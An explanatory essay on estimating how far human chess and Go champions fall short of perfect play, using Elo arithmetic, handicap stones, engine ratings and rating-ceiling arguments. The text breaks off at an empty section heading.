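# How far top human players are from perfect play in chess and Go

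## Perfect play, ratings and handicap stones

Chess and Go are board games for two players who take turns, with no dice and no hidden information. In chess, each player tries to checkmate the other's king. In Go, the players place black and white stones on the intersections of a grid, normally 19 lines by 19, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Both games have professional players and world champions, but no human can now expect to beat the programs that play them, called engines, on even terms.

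Chess and Go each have a best possible way to play, in a strict mathematical sense, but nobody knows what it is. Attempts to estimate how far a world champion falls short of it rely on the rating scale in chess and the handicap stone in Go, which players developed to compare themselves with each other.

### Why each game has a value

Working backwards from the end of the game shows that a best way to play exists. In a position where every available move ends the game, the player to move can compare the results and choose the best, so the position has a definite value, such as a win for White. One move earlier, the player chooses among positions whose values are already settled, so that position has a definite value too. Repeating this step eventually reaches the opening position, provided that games cannot go on forever. Chess has rules that declare a draw when positions keep recurring, and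 Go has rules against repeating a position.

A position's game value is its outcome when both sides play perfectly. A mistake is a move that lowers this value for the player who makes it. Suppose White can move either a rook or a knight. After the rook move, Black can reply with a move that draws or one that loses, and will choose the draw. After the knight move, every reply loses. The position is therefore a win for White, and the rook move is a mistake, however good White's game looks afterwards. Perfect play contains no mistakes, but perfect players can play differently, since a position often has many moves that keep its value.

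The value of the opening position in chess is a win for White, a draw or a win for Black. *How strong are computer chess players* (2019), a blog essay on the distance between engines and perfect chess, leans towards a draw, because strong players, human and machine, draw more often with each other than weak ones do. Most chess players would agree, but a pattern in imperfect games doesn't prove it. In Go, where every game ends with a count, the value is a number of points.

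For small endgames, programmers have carried out the backward calculation in full and stored the results in a tablebase, a file that gives the value of every position with up to a certain number of pieces. The program starts from all the checkmates. It marks a position as won if the player to move can reach a position already marked as lost for the opponent, and as lost if every move leads to a position the opponent wins. It repeats these two steps until it can mark no more positions. The remaining positions are draws, because each side can avoid defeat indefinitely. In 2019 the complete tables covered positions with up to seven pieces, kings included, compared with the 32 at the start of a game. The blog essay described eight-piece tables as some way off.

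Chess and Go have too many positions to solve by checking each one. Chess has about 10^44 or 10^45 legal positions, and a machine that solved a billion billion of them every second would need more than a hundred million times the present age of the universe. Go has about 2 × 10^170 legal positions on the full board, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe (around 10^80). *How strong are computer chess players* also claims that there are more chess positions than particles in the universe, but that is true only of the number of possible chess games.

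Counting all possible positions somewhat overstates the difficulty of perfect play. A perfect player needs only one good move for each reply the opponent might make, and can ignore positions that such play never reaches. A perfect strategy for chess might therefore fit into a feasible amount of storage, but nobody knows how to find one without an enormous search. Working back from checkmates towards the opening is no shortcut. Any decisive game, replayed in reverse, gives a path from a checkmate to the first move, but we can't tell from that path whether the loser could have avoided defeat. The game designer Frank Lantz, interviewing the American Go teacher Nate Morse in August 2026, said that Go also has a solution, but that finding it may take more computation than is physically possible.

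### What an Elo rating measures

With no perfect player available for comparison, chess players measure themselves against one another. The standard method comes from the physicist Arpad Elo. Each player has a number, and the difference between two players' numbers predicts how they will score against each other, where a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. If D is the opponent's rating minus the player's own, the player's expected score per game is

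E = 1/(1 + 10^(D/400)).

When the two ratings are equal, D is 0 and E is one half. Solving the formula for D gives the rating gap for a given score, D = 400 × log10(1/E − 1). If the weaker player scores 25%, 1/E − 1 is 3 and the gap is 400 × log10(3), or 191 points, so this is also the gap at which the stronger player scores 75%. If the weaker player scores 1%, 1/E − 1 is 99 and the gap is 798 points.

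| Rating gap | Expected score of the stronger player | Expected score of the weaker player |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 100 | 64% | 36% |
| 191 | 75% | 25% |
| 382 | 90% | 10% |
| 573 | 96.4% | 3.6% |
| 798 | 99% | 1% |

A gap of 191 rating points, at which the better player scores 75%, is a convenient unit called a skill level. Each further skill level triples the ratio between the two players' scores, from 3:1 to 9:1 and then 27:1. A player who scores 1% is a little over four skill levels below the opponent.

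After each game, the federation that runs the list compares the result with the prediction and adjusts both ratings. A player who draws with a much weaker opponent loses points, and the opponent gains them. Over many games, the ratings settle at levels where the predictions roughly match the results.

This procedure does not measure the quality of the moves. The formula uses only the differences between ratings, so adding a thousand points to every rating would not change any prediction. A rating has meaning only within a pool of players linked by games, either directly or through chains of common opponents. A club player will probably never face a world champion, but the best player at the club may have played someone who has, and a few such links are enough to place the club player and the champion on one scale.

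Those links depend on the assumption that rating differences add up. If Anna takes 75% of the points from Boris, and Boris takes 75% from Clara, the formula predicts that Anna will take 90% from Clara. This prediction can fail, for instance because one player's style happens to work well against another's. The errors are small when the ratings are close, but a comparison across a thousand points or more depends almost entirely on the assumption, because direct games between players so far apart provide very little information.

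A one-sided match gives only a rough idea of the rating gap between two players. Nineteen wins and a draw in twenty games is a score of 97.5%, which translates to a gap of about 640 points, but a single different result would move that figure by a hundred points or more. For twenty wins out of twenty, the formula has no finite answer. *How strong are computer chess players* uses the customary figure of 800 and says the true gap could be anything from there upwards. But the gap could also be well below 800, because, leaving draws aside, a player only about 320 points stronger would win all twenty games one time in twenty. A player 3,000 points stronger would be expected to produce the same result.

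The expected score also doesn't show the mix of wins, draws and losses. Over 100 games, a 75% score can mean 75 wins and 25 losses, or 50 wins and 50 draws. Elo treats these as equal, although the weaker player never won a game in the second case.

### Komi and handicap stones

Go players have a second measure of strength, because Go has a natural way to help the weaker side. In an even game, Black moves first and White receives compensation points called komi, usually 6.5 or 7.5 today depending on the rules. The half point prevents ties. Fair komi is in effect a guess at the game value of the empty board. If Black wins by seven points with perfect play on both sides, a komi of seven makes the game even. Nobody has proved what the fair value is. Morse, in the conversation with Lantz, recalls that the first komi was something like 3.5 and that players later raised it to about 7.5.

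A weaker player can take handicap stones, which go on the board before White's first move. Converting these stones to points requires knowing what a single move is worth at the start of the game. The Go writer antti (2020) derives this value in *Table*. Suppose fair komi is 7 points. With Black to move on an empty board and no komi, Black is 7 points ahead. If Black passes, White has the first move, and by symmetry Black is 7 points behind. Passing loses Black 14 points, so one full move at the start is worth twice komi, or about 14 points, which is also what Morse means by one full stone.

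A two-stone handicap is worth one and a half moves, despite its name. Black places two stones before White moves, which is the same as Black playing, White passing, and Black playing again. White's pass gives Black one full extra move. Black also keeps the advantage of moving first, which is worth half a move. In an even game White gets 7 points of komi to cancel that advantage, but in a handicap game White gets only half a point, to rule out ties. By the same reasoning, the traditional "one-stone" handicap, in which Black moves first without giving komi, is worth half a move.

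This makes traditional handicaps awkward to add up. In antti's example, player A is even with B at a one-stone handicap, and B is even with C at the same handicap. With a komi of 6.5, the two gaps add up to 13 points. But if A gives C two stones, C receives 19.5 points, 6.5 more than the difference between them. "Two stones stronger" can therefore mean 28 points or about 20, depending on whether the speaker means full moves or a traditional handicap.

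Morse estimates that Black starts a two-stone game 18 to 18.5 points ahead, close to what the open-source engine KataGo displays when it evaluates the position. The arithmetic above gives 20.5 points, which is one and a half moves at 14 points each, less White's half point. In 2020 antti found the same discrepancy using KataGo. The engine's direct estimate for two stones was 17.9 points, but the komi at which it rated the game as even was 21.5.

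| Handicap stones | Extra moves for Black | KataGo's direct estimate, points | Komi at which KataGo rated the game even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 17.9 | 21.5 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 30.8 | 35 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 46.2 | 51.5 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 59.4 | 64 |
| 6 | 5.5 | 72.4 | 79.5 |
| 7 | 6.5 | 87.5 | 92 |
| 8 | 7.5 | 98.7 | 108 |
| 9 | 8.5 | 110.7 | 122.5 |

The discrepancy came to light at nine stones, where KataGo directly estimated that White was 110.7 points behind but still rated White as clearly worse off when antti gave White a komi of 110. KataGo's estimates are less dependable in lopsided positions, which were rare in its training. A reader's comment under the table cites a 1969 textbook by Haruyama and Nagahara, which put nine stones at about 140 points based on games that professionals had played out.

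In the revised column, each stone after the second adds between 12.5 and 16.5 points, with an average of 14.4, so 14 points per full stone is a good approximation throughout the range. Most of the uncertainty is in the starting figure for two stones. Players and commentators use 18, which is good enough for most purposes, but the true figure could be two or three points higher.

A handicap stone measures an advantage on the board, while a rating gap measures how often the stronger player wins. Converting between them requires knowing how often the 14-point lead from one stone lasts to the end of the game, which depends on the players. Beginners lose such a lead several times in a game, but between two very strong engines it almost certainly decides the result.

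### The best humans and the best engines at the end of 2026

Magnus Carlsen still leads the December 2026 rating list of FIDE, the international chess federation. ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026) reports that he lost almost 20 points at one event in Budapest and fell to 2804, his lowest rating since November 2010. Fabiano Caruana and Hikaru Nakamura are each 12 points behind him, and the rating formula predicts that he would score less than 52% against either. His peak of 2882, in 2014, is the highest rating any human has reached. By the same formula, the Carlsen of 2014 would score about 61% against the Carlsen of today. This assumes that a rating point meant the same in both years, though the pool of players has changed a good deal in between.

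In Go the leading player is Shin Jinseo of South Korea, who in July 2026 won a three-game match against KataGo with a two-stone handicap. Go's professional associations in East Asia rank players by titles and dan grades, so the usual ratings come from an unofficial site, Go Ratings, which applies a method related to Elo to professional results. It has rated Shin above 3,850, roughly 120 points ahead of the next player, and a lead of that size predicts that he would win two out of three games between them. Morse considers Shin more dominant in Go than Carlsen is in chess, and Shin's 120-point lead, compared with Carlsen's 12, supports this. A Go rating of 3,850 can't be compared directly with a chess rating of 2804, because the two scales have separate player pools and zero points.

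Stockfish, a free program developed by volunteers, is the strongest widely used chess engine. Version 19 came out on 5 September 2026, and Stockfish (2026) reports a gain of up to 44 Elo points over version 18, equivalent to a score of about 56%. In the same tests, version 19 won more than three times as many game pairs as it lost, where a pair is two games from the same opening with the colours switched. An engine's gains over its predecessor tend to be smaller against other opponents.

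Independent testers also run engines against each other and publish the results. The best known is a volunteer group called Computer Chess Rating Lists (CCRL). Its May 2026 list for fast games rated Stockfish 17.1, running on eight processors, at 3792 (CCRL, 2026). The list covers 2,782 programs and almost two million games, so the rating is a precise measure of strength relative to other engines, with a margin of ten points either way.

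### Why engine ratings and human ratings do not line up

Stockfish's rating of 3792 and Carlsen's of 2804 are not directly comparable, because they come from pools of players that hardly ever play each other. If they were comparable, the gap would be 988 points, and by the Elo formula Carlsen would score about a third of one percent, or one draw in every 150 games.

Even among engines the absolute level is partly a matter of bookkeeping. In the September 2026 update of the CCRL lists, Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, gives Stockfish 18 a rating of 4093 at Fischer Random, a form of chess with shuffled starting positions, and 3829 at Chess324, another variant of the same kind. The program is the same. The opponents, the testing conditions and the starting point of the scale differ, and the two ratings end up 264 points apart. (Tests of Stockfish 19 were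 only beginning that week.)

Ratings also depend on the statistical method used to calculate them. In *which is more realistic in human terms, ccrl or cegt?*, the grandmaster and engine developer Larry Kaufman compared CCRL's list with that of a second testing group, CEGT. The two agree at around 3500, but for engines about as strong as a good amateur, with FIDE-equivalent ratings of 2100 to 2400, CCRL's ratings are perhaps 200 to 250 points higher. Kaufman attributes this to the rating software, which treats large differences in strength differently on the two lists. The same difference in strength therefore spans more points on CEGT's list than on CCRL's, and no engine-only test could show which is right for humans.

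Playing conditions also make the CCRL and FIDE scales diverge. CCRL's fast games allow two minutes plus one second a move, on hardware equivalent to a desktop processor from 2013, while FIDE's main list is for slow games. The engines get their first moves from a shared opening book, whereas humans choose and memorise their own openings. *CCRL scaling versus human player* (lkaufman, 2019) quotes a forum user who pointed out that humans therefore play well above their general level until their preparation runs out. An engine also plays better on a faster computer, so its rating applies to the program running on a particular machine.

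Engine enthusiasts have tried to write down a conversion all the same. One rule of thumb, posted in the forum thread *a direct comparison of FIDE and CCRL rating systems*, is

FIDE rating = 0.70 × CCRL rating + 840.

The two scales agree at 2800, and above that every 100 CCRL points are worth only 70 FIDE points. Stockfish's 3792 becomes 3494, and the gap to Carlsen falls from 988 points to 690. Another conversion that has circulated flattens out much more sharply near the top, so that an engine at 3400 on CCRL's scale would have a FIDE rating of just 2926. Here is what the choices imply for Carlsen, at 2804, against such an engine:

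| Conversion | FIDE equivalent of CCRL 3400 | Carlsen's expected score |
|---|---|---|
| None, taken at face value | 3400 | 3% |
| Rule of thumb | 3220 | 8% |
| Flattened curve | 2926 | 33% |

Anyone who has watched grandmasters play modern engines will find a third of the points hard to believe. Laskos, a contributor to the same thread, raised a similar doubt about one fitted curve, which implied that a 2800-rated grandmaster would do better against Stockfish 7 than Rybka 2.1, an engine about a decade older, would do on identical hardware. The thread also contains a warning that extending such a curve beyond its data is useless. The rule of thumb deserves some of the same suspicion, because humans and engines have played hardly any serious games above 3000, where one would most like to use it.

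Better data would not be very hard to get. *How strong are computer chess players* proposes a ladder of deliberately weakened engines, set about 200 points apart from 2800 upwards. Top humans could play the weakest of them with some hope of winning, and games between engines could cover the rest of the ladder. Until someone plays enough of these games, the rating gap between the best humans and the best engines on the FIDE scale is uncertain by a few hundred points. Any conclusion about humans drawn from an engine's rating includes that uncertainty.

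### Headroom

Headroom is the distance between the best human players and perfect play. It is naturally measured in rating points or skill levels in chess, and in stones or points of territory in Go. The Go units are easier to interpret because a perfect player's advantage over Shin would appear directly as points on the board. The Elo scale has no maximum, and a perfect chess player would get a finite rating only if an opponent sometimes drew with it.

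One reason to estimate the distance to perfect play is curiosity about the games, and about whether centuries of study have brought people most of the way there or only a small part of it. Engines already play far better than the human champions, and their makers still report gains with each release, but a gain over last year's version doesn't show how much improvement is left.

The gap between champions and perfect play also limits the handicap a stronger player can overcome. A player who starts behind can catch up only if the opponent makes mistakes. If a Go champion typically loses 25 points a game through mistakes against perfect replies, a champion who starts 60 points ahead should beat a perfect player or anyone else, unless the opponent can provoke far more mistakes than the champion usually makes.

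## Which perfect player is meant

Perfect players can choose differently among moves that keep the game value, so two of them can get very different results against an opponent who makes mistakes. Before asking how far Carlsen or Shin is from a perfect player, we need to know how that player chooses among those moves.

### Ways of breaking ties

In a discussion of perfect chess on the web forum LessWrong, polytope described three perfect players who choose differently among equally good moves. The developer of a leading chess engine, cosmobobak, described an exploiting player there, who maximizes only the expected score against one known opponent.

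| Player | In a won position | In a drawn position | In a lost position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random perfect player | Any move that keeps the win, at random | Any move that keeps the draw, at random | Any legal move, at random |
| Fast-finishing perfect player | A move that wins soonest | Any move that keeps the draw, at random | A move that loses latest |
| Engine-guided perfect player | A strong engine's favourite among the moves that keep the win | The engine's favourite among the moves that keep the draw | The engine's favourite among all moves |
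| Exploiting player | The move with the best expected score against this opponent | The same | The same |

In chess, the random perfect player eventually wins won positions. Players can claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. If the game value takes this rule into account, a move that wastes too much time is a mistake because it turns a win into a draw. The random perfect player may shuffle pieces for a while, but it will give checkmate before a draw can be claimed.

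The exploiting player will make a mistake on purpose if the opponent is unlikely to punish it, so this player's strategy depends on the opponent. Against an opponent who plays perfectly, no mistake can help, so the exploiting player also plays perfectly.

### Tic-tac-toe

Tic-tac-toe is small enough to check all this by hand or with a short program. Juul's *255168 ways of playing tic tac toe* describes a random perfect player, a program that searches every possible game and then chooses at random among the best moves.

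Tic-tac-toe is a draw with perfect play, whichever square the first player takes. But the openings differ in how easily the second player can go wrong. After a corner opening, the centre is the only one of the eight replies that doesn't lose. After a centre opening, the four corners are safe and the four edges lose. After an edge opening, the safe replies are the centre, the two nearest corners and the opposite edge.

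Suppose the second player in tic-tac-toe makes the first reply at random and plays perfectly from then on. A perfect player who always opens in a corner wins seven games in eight and draws the other, for a score of 93.75%. A perfect player who chooses at random among perfect moves opens in a corner only four times in nine, wins two thirds of the games and draws the rest, for a score of 83.3%. By the Elo formula, these scores correspond to leads of 470 and 280 points over this opponent. The two players therefore differ by about 190 points, or roughly one skill level, although both play perfectly and would draw every game against each other.

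The centre is sometimes the better opening, though. Many beginners know that it is a strong square. If the opponent takes the centre whenever it is free and otherwise replies at random, they never make a losing first reply to the corner opening, but they make one half the time against the centre opening. The best tie-break therefore depends on which mistakes the opponent makes.

The best move against a fallible opponent is sometimes one that would lose to perfect play. *The Enduring Appeal of Tic-Tac-Toe*, adapted from Gardner's 1957 magazine column, gives an example. The cells are numbered from 1 to 9, row by row from the top left, and a novice opens in cell 8, the middle of the bottom row. If the machine replies in cell 3, the top right corner, it is theoretically lost, but the novice can win only by taking cell 9, and cell 4 looks more tempting because it prepares two traps. If the novice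 takes 4, the machine takes 9 and threatens to complete the right-hand column, so the novice has to block at 6. The machine then takes the centre, which gives it two diagonals that each need one more mark, and the novice can block only one.

Whether the machine should take this gamble depends on the novice. Suppose a sound reply would lead to a draw, and so would any continuation other than 4 or 9 after the gamble. The machine's expected score after the gamble is then one half, plus half the chance that the novice plays 4, minus half the chance that the novice plays 9, so the gamble is right whenever the novice is more likely to play 4 than 9. Gardner adds that a real master of the game would study each opponent's style and allow for the opponent's improvement with experience.

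Frank Lantz makes the same distinction for poker in his interview with Nate Morse. Perfect poker is play that no opponent can exploit, but Lantz points out that it wins much less money than it could. Someone who plays this way against a drunk tourist is playing badly if the aim is to win as much as possible. People expect this in poker because it involves hidden cards and bluffing. Lantz was surprised to find something similar at the highest level of Go, which he had thought of as "just a math problem".

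### A perfect chess player who rarely wins

If the starting position in chess is a draw, as most players believe, a random perfect player might be rather unimpressive. White has twenty possible first moves, and cosmobobak assumes that all but two of them (pushing the f-pawn one square or the g-pawn two) keep the draw. A random perfect player would then choose one of grandmasters' four usual first moves less than a quarter of the time.

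The same thing would happen on later moves. When a position is comfortable, many inferior moves still draw, and the random perfect player is as likely to choose one of them as a good one. The position gets worse until only a few moves still draw, and from then on the player always chooses one of them. This definition of perfection rules out losing moves but doesn't favour moves that might lead to a win. An opponent who is comfortably better has few difficult decisions and therefore few chances to go wrong.

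In *Perfect play*, a forum thread by Tsvetkov, Henk, Laskos and others, Uri Blass expected that a player who only avoids theoretical mistakes would usually draw with Stockfish. He thought such a player would make moves that look weak to a human and then find the only way to hold the position.

One participant in the LessWrong discussion guessed that a random perfect player would draw 97 to 99% of games even against grandmasters. This player can't lose, so it would win the rest and score between 50.5% and 51.5%, which corresponds to a rating 3 to 10 points above the grandmasters. A perfect player who drew every game would end up with its opponents' average rating, whether they were grandmasters or beginners.

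Nobody can test these guesses in full chess, because a random perfect player needs the value of every position. But the mechanism is plausible, and tablebases allow a smaller version of the experiment. Researchers could start from drawn seven-piece endgames and compare how often each way of breaking ties beats an engine without tablebase access.

A perfect player guided by an engine would avoid drifting into poor positions. If it used Stockfish's judgement, it would be Stockfish without the theoretical mistakes, but it still might not win many games against Stockfish itself. By cosmobobak's estimate, Stockfish 17 beats itself in less than 1% of games from the normal starting position, which suggests that it rarely makes a losing mistake there. Self-play is limited evidence of this, because two copies of an engine have the same blind spots, and some of their draws may contain mistakes that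 neither copy noticed.

The exploiting player could do much better by steering toward lively positions that Stockfish handles badly. In cosmobobak's view, the exploiting player and the random perfect player are probably thousands of Elo points apart when measured against Stockfish. If the random perfect player scores about 50%, then with a gap of even 1,000 points the exploiting player would score 99.7%.

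### Chess with occasional random moves

Another proposal from the LessWrong discussion removes most of the ties by changing the game. Each move a player chooses has a small probability, say 1 in 100,000, of being replaced by a random legal move. The value of a position is then an expected score, which can be any number between 0 and 1, so two moves will rarely have exactly the same value. This makes best play in the variant nearly unique, and a player can use the same strategy in ordinary chess.

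This strategy favours positions in which a random slip would hurt the opponent more than the player. It would still be perfect in chess games of normal length. In a game of 100 moves by each side, the chance that at least one move is random is about 0.2%, which is far too small to justify turning a draw into a loss. In tic-tac-toe, a random first reply loses seven times in eight after a corner opening and half the time after a centre opening, so on that reply alone the strategy favours the corner.

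Cosmobobak agreed that this player would probably score better against Stockfish than a random perfect player, and expected a version that assumes only the opponent can make mistakes to do better still. The proposal's weakness is that strong players don't make random mistakes. A random legal move often gives away a piece, whereas an engine's mistakes are subtle and tend to occur in particular kinds of position. A player that prepares for random moves may therefore look for the wrong opportunities.

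### Results that run in a circle

Elo ratings can also mispredict results between these players. Suppose a player tuned to beat Stockfish sometimes plays a theoretically losing move because Stockfish won't find the refutation. This player scores 75% against Stockfish, while a random perfect player scores 50%. The Elo formula puts the tuned player 191 points above the random perfect player and predicts that the tuned player will score 75% against it. But the random perfect player always wins from a won position, so the tuned player loses every game in which it plays a losing move. The tuned player can't win any games in return, so it must score less than 50%.

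No three ratings fit these results, because the tuned player outscores Stockfish, Stockfish scores level with the random perfect player, and the random perfect player outscores the tuned player. This circle depends on the tuned player keeping the same style against everyone. An exploiting player that recognised the random perfect player would switch to sound moves and draw.

Game theorists call results non-transitive when A beats B and B beats C but A doesn't beat C. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proves that Go contains non-transitive cycles of at least 2^1000 players. In the proof, each player places the first stones in a pattern that encodes an identity number. Both players then look up the pair of numbers in a prearranged table, and the one listed as the loser resigns. The table can produce any set of results, including a cycle, but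 nobody who was trying to win would play this way.

A more modest construction shows how much ratings can depend on the pool of players. During lightvector and moha's exchange in the Go forum discussion *"Indefinite improvement" for AlphaZero-like engines*, a contributor called hyperpape imagined a perfect player's game against itself, and a series of players who copy that game until each makes one losing move. The first player errs on move 1, the second on move 2 and so on, so whichever colours they play, the one who errs later always wins. Ratings in a pool of only these players could span tens of thousands of points. Moha objected that the players are almost identical in strength, because anyone else would soon depart from that game and then face perfect play.

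### Counting points in Go

In Go, perfect play can be defined by the margin in points rather than just the result. A player who is winning by seven points can give away six of them without making a mistake if only the result matters. If the margin matters, any move that loses even one point against the best replies is a mistake, so far fewer moves are perfect.

Go engines differ in whether they play only to win or also to win by more points. AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, chose moves to maximize its probability of winning and often gave up points when it was ahead. Human observers called these moves slack. KataGo also factors in its estimate of the score, so according to Morse it favors winning by several points over winning by half a point.

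Even a player who maximises the score needs a way to break ties. Two moves can lead to the same final margin against best replies, but one can be much harder for the opponent to answer correctly. When Morse estimates how much a perfect player would gain against KataGo, he specifies a player "without knowledge of what KataGo will mess up", and a player with that knowledge could gain more.

Close to perfection, small differences in points might also greatly affect results. KataGo's developer David Wu (screen name Lightvector) imagined four players who give up an average of 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 points' worth of advantage per game, with little variation. Apart from komi, the final score has to be a whole number of points, so a tiny advantage may decide who gets the last point. If the opening position is finely balanced, each player could beat the next weaker one in more than 90% of games, and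 several skill levels would fit into less than half a point. Moha doubted that these differences would hold against a wide range of opponents. Wu presented the model as hard to rule out rather than as a likely description of Go.

### Perfect players in handicap games

The choice of perfect player matters most when that player gives a handicap. If a chess player gives queen odds and the position is theoretically lost, every legal move still loses, so the random perfect player picks any legal move at random and will soon be much further behind. The fast-finishing player delays checkmate for as long as possible against perfect replies, which may mean giving up more pieces to gain a few moves. Neither has any reason to set a trap. Engines trained to give piece odds to humans instead look for positions that humans find difficult.

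In Go, a player who maximises the score has a reason to keep trying, because every point Black loses through a mistake reduces White's deficit. Such a player is therefore the natural reference for a handicap measured in stones or points, but still won't take calculated risks.

Suppose a trap loses White one point if Black answers correctly, but Black answers incorrectly 30% of the time and loses five points by doing so. Black's errors gain White 1.5 points on average, so White comes out half a point ahead after subtracting the point the trap gives up. The score-maximising player would never play this move. An exploiting player who found twenty such chances in a game would gain ten points on average, which is most of a stone.

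KataGo has a handicap mode that works partly along these lines. Morse explains that its developers trained versions of the engine against each other with different numbers of playouts, or simulated continuations. In a handicap game, the engine plays as if its opponent were a copy of itself with fewer playouts, so it tries aggressive moves that such a copy couldn't refute. But a human professional may make quite different mistakes from a weakened KataGo.

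### How much the choice matters

One could reasonably object that these distinctions hardly matter among real players. Czarnecki and colleagues sampled around 1,000 artificial players for each of several games and found that cycles were most common at middling skill and rarer among the strongest players. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (Sanjaya, Wang and Yang, 2021) found the same pattern in human chess, using a collection of more than a billion online games. Cycles were most common at ratings of about 1300 to 1700, where most players were, and less common at higher ratings. This evidence suggests that a stronger player usually beats a weaker one regardless of style, especially towards the top.

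Kai Laskos, replying to Blass in the *Perfect play* thread, argued that one can just choose a definition, and suggested a complete tablebase that plays engines of various strengths without trying to fool them. He expected its rating to be close to the estimates contributors had extrapolated from draw rates. But the tables he had in mind record the distance to the next capture or pawn move on the way to a win or a loss, which provides no guidance in a drawn position. If chess is a draw, this player still needs a way to choose among drawing moves, and Laskos gave no reason why the choice wouldn't affect its score.

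The studies of cycles don't settle the matter either, because the players in them were neither perfect nor tuned to a particular opponent. They suggest that style matters less as ordinary players improve, but they don't show how a player who is indifferent between all drawing moves would score against Stockfish. The choice of perfect player could easily affect a rating of perfect chess more than any other assumption. It probably matters less for Go measured in points, since a score-maximising player takes every point the opponent gives away.

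Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist who studies chess ratings, avoids choosing a perfect player. In *CSE702 Fall 2025 Week 3 Monday* (2025), notes from a University at Buffalo seminar on chess, he calls a strategy top-class if it scores at least 25% against every possible opponent. "God" here is "a universal quantifier over all possible players", so a claim about how well Stockfish would do against God covers the random perfect player, the engine-guided one and the player who has studied only Stockfish.

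This is a much harder test than a match against any one perfect player. If an engine always plays the same move in the same position, an opponent who knows the program can search in advance for a game that the engine loses and then repeat it every time. Regan therefore requires engines to randomise their moves a little. Human champions already vary their play, so an opponent could learn Carlsen's habits but could not rely on replaying a game that Carlsen had lost.

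## Limits on the chess rating scale from draws and rare upsets

Under the Elo formula, each expected score corresponds to a rating gap. If a player would average at least some minimum score against every possible opponent, no opponent can be rated higher by more than the corresponding gap. Adding that gap to the player's rating gives a ceiling for everyone, including a perfect player. Several estimates of the rating of perfect chess use this method, but they are based on different weaker players and different assumptions about how well those players would score.

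### One draw in fifty

*Intrinsic Ratings Compendium* (Regan, 2012) considers a 2800-rated player, such as the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik. If he draws one game in fifty against an opponent and loses the rest, he scores 1%. Under the rating formula, that score corresponds to a gap of 798 points, so the opponent is rated just under 3600. Regan offered this argument as a sanity check on a separate formula, based on the size of players' errors, which gave 3571 for perfect play. In a 2013 interview with Goldowsky, published in *How to Catch a Chess Cheater*, Regan still put perfect play at 3600 and thought that engines, then rated 3200 or 3300, were getting close.

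The arithmetic is fine, but nobody has measured how often Kramnik would draw. The claim has to hold against every opponent, including one who has studied his games and avoids all the quiet lines. The ceiling is also quite sensitive to the answer:

| How often a 2800 player draws | Score | Rating gap | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 game in 10 | 5% | 512 | 3312 |
| 1 game in 50 | 1% | 798 | 3598 |
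| 1 game in 100 | 0.5% | 920 | 3720 |
| 1 game in 500 | 0.1% | 1,200 | 4000 |
| 1 game in 5,000 | 0.01% | 1,600 | 4400 |

Each tenfold drop in a grandmaster's draw rate against a perfect player raises the rating ceiling by about 400 points. It is hard to judge whether that rate would be one game in 50 or one in 500, because nobody has ever played such an opponent, and the difference moves the ceiling from 3600 to 4000.

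Drawing one game in fifty against a perfect player seems achievable for Kramnik. He doesn't have to play as well as his opponent, and with White he can aim for a simplified position that he knows is drawn. He only has to get through one such game without a losing mistake. But a perfect player who wanted to win would keep the position complicated for as long as possible, and Kramnik could lose through a single mistake.

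The argument also relies on the formula at a gap of 800 points, where few human games exist to check it against. Stockfish 17.1's CCRL rating of 3792 is above Regan's ceiling, but the rule of thumb for converting it to the FIDE scale gives 3494. If that conversion is right and the ceiling is 3598, Stockfish would score at least 35% against a perfect player.

### A quarter of the points against everyone

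Regan's 2025 seminar notes at the University at Buffalo replace Kramnik with Stockfish 17. If Stockfish 17 is top-class, meaning it scores at least 25% against every possible opponent, no player can be rated more than 191 points above it. Regan rounds this to 200, concludes that no rating can go beyond the 3800s, and suggests 3500 to 4000 as a reasonable range for perfect play.

This argument depends on a rating for Stockfish as well as a minimum score. Regan's conclusion implies a rating somewhere in the 3600s, but he doesn't give a source for it. Adding 191 points to the CCRL rating of Stockfish 17.1 gives a ceiling of 3983, and adding them to the converted rating gives 3685. Much of the width of Regan's range could therefore come from not knowing where engines belong on the human scale. But if Stockfish 17 is top-class, perfect play is at most one skill level above it, whatever Stockfish's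 rating is.

Regan calls it plausible that the best engines are top-class when they run on ordinary hardware, with two hours per player plus 30 seconds per move, and choose their moves with a little randomness. Stockfish would have to draw half its games to score 25% without winning any. That would be remarkable against an opponent who knows all its weaknesses, but drawing is much easier than winning if the starting position is a draw.

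If White can force a win from the start, the premise is much harder to believe. A perfect player would then win every game with White, so Stockfish would need to score 50% in its White games to reach 25% overall. That means winning about half of those games, or drawing all of them, against perfect defence. The change would be smaller for Kramnik, who would need to draw one White game in 25 instead of one game in 50.

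### Friedel's ceiling near 4000

Friedel (2026), a co-founder of the chess software company ChessBase, predicts in *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?* that no player or program will ever get beyond a rating of about 4000. He argues that chess is a draw with perfect play, so a computer that calculates deeply enough can always draw, however much faster its opponent's hardware is. He estimates that computers will reach this point at around 4000.

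Much of the article is a conversation in which Friedel asks ChatGPT to guess his reasoning. He also has it draw a graph of ratings that levels off at 4000. Because he specified that number in his request, the graph is not evidence for it. One reader complained about the method. Another, genem, more usefully noted that the argument covers only the traditional starting position. Some of the shuffled positions used in Fischer Random might be winning for White.

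Friedel's argument for a rating ceiling is good but slightly incomplete. If an engine never loses, nobody can score more than 50% against it, so nobody can get ahead of it through their direct games. But another player could still earn a higher rating by beating weaker opponents more often. For example, the random perfect player never loses, yet its rating might be close to that of whoever it plays. A rating ceiling therefore requires an engine that is both hard to beat and good at beating others.

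Draws do leave less room at the top of the rating scale. If an engine draws 90% of its games against the most dangerous possible opponent and loses the rest, it scores 45%, which puts the opponent 35 points ahead. With 98% draws, the lead is only 7 points. This supports Friedel's view that progress eventually stops showing up in ratings, but doesn't establish whether that happens at 3700, 4000 or 4500. The answer depends on how often weaker players would hold a draw, and Friedel gives no figures for this. If the ceiling is 4000, a 2800 player would draw one game in 500 against a player at that level, on the assumptions of the table above.

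### Players who move at random

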